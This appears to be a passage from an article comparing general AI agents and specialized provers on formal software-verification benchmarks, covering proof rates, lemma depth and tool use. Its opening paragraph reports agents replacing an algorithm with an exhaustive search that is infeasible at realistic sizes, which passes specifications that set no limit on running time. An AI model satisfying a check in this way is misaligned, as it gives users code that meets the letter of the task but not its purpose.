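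Both GPT-5.5 configurations and Claude Opus 4.8 solved the whole repository when they could write their own code. They replaced the algorithm with one that tries every assignment and keeps the cheapest, which makes optimality easy to prove by induction over the list of assignments. This requires checking 3.6 million assignments for ten workers and is infeasible for twenty. The proof is sound, but the specifications, like those for AxDafny's competition problems, don't limit running time.

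Having to write the code can also leave an agent with no proved specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for a data-compression library in proof-only mode, but none in code-and-proof mode, because it left three functions unwritten and the project no longer compiled. Across the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 360 fewer specifications when it also had to write the code, while GPT-5.5 at extra high effort proved 42 more.

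Long chains of lemmas are hard even for agents with tools. Ye and colleagues counted the layers of helper lemmas each specification needed in the repositories that GPT-5.5 at extra high effort had solved in proof-only mode. In the other runs, agents proved over 80% of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas. For specifications that needed four or more layers, the rate was 51% in code-and-proof mode and 39% in proof-only mode.

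The hard part is often finding the right lemma to prove. For a smart contract that acts as a digital piggy bank, every configuration proved the same 17 of 23 specifications. Those 17 describe a single call to the contract. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires an invariant that holds across any sequence of calls, and no agent found one.

### What a specialized prover would need

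A longer context window would probably not be enough. The curated context in VeriSoftBench averages about 6,000 tokens and includes the right lemmas from other files, yet Goedel-Prover-V2 solved only two more tasks with it than with the full context. The prover would have to learn to reason about unfamiliar definitions, as Goedel-Code-Prover did for small programs.

Vero would also require it to work across files. For one repository, a contract that collects deposits in a tree structure, GPT-5.5 wrote 6,052 lines of proof in four files, with 99 helper theorems. A model trained to write one proof for one statement has no training in editing several files, keeping a project compiling, or searching it for lemmas. Searching takes up much of an agent's effort. In two exploratory evaluations by Lwin, agents used 51% to 65% of their tool calls to navigate the repository and only 10% to 20% to compile.

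A general agent could do that work and call a specialized prover for individual lemmas. Neither study tested this combination, because Xin and colleagues ran each system on its own and Ye and colleagues ran no specialized prover. The closest software experiment is WybeCoder's on VERINA, where GPT-5 did worse with Goedel Prover than alone. The idea has worked better in competition mathematics. Lwin lists 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems (70%) as solved by Hilbert, which combines a general model with a specialized prover. Goedel-Prover-V2 alone reached 13.0%. General agents without a specialized prover have since solved the whole set.

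Vero contains some lemmas that might suit a small prover. In the deposit contract, half the helper proofs are at most 19 lines long. In another repository, Claude Opus 4.8 had to prove that its version of a short function agreed with the reference version, and it returned to this lemma in 16 separate scratch files. A prover that is cheap to run could have tried it hundreds of times. But many of the unsolved specifications needed an invariant that no agent had stated, and a prover that only receives finished statements can't supply one. Using a small prover for such lemmas therefore seems more likely to lower the cost of a repository than to raise the number of repositories that agents complete.

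LFG Labs' *Verity Benchmark* would be a simpler place to test a small prover. It has 135 tasks based on real Ethereum smart contracts. In each task, the contract and specification are fixed and the prover has to prove one theorem in one file, so it wouldn't need to edit a whole project. Every model can use the same library of general lemmas as the reference proofs, which reduces the disadvantage of unfamiliar definitions. The three models LFG Labs list for the first version, GLM 5.2, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7, are all general.
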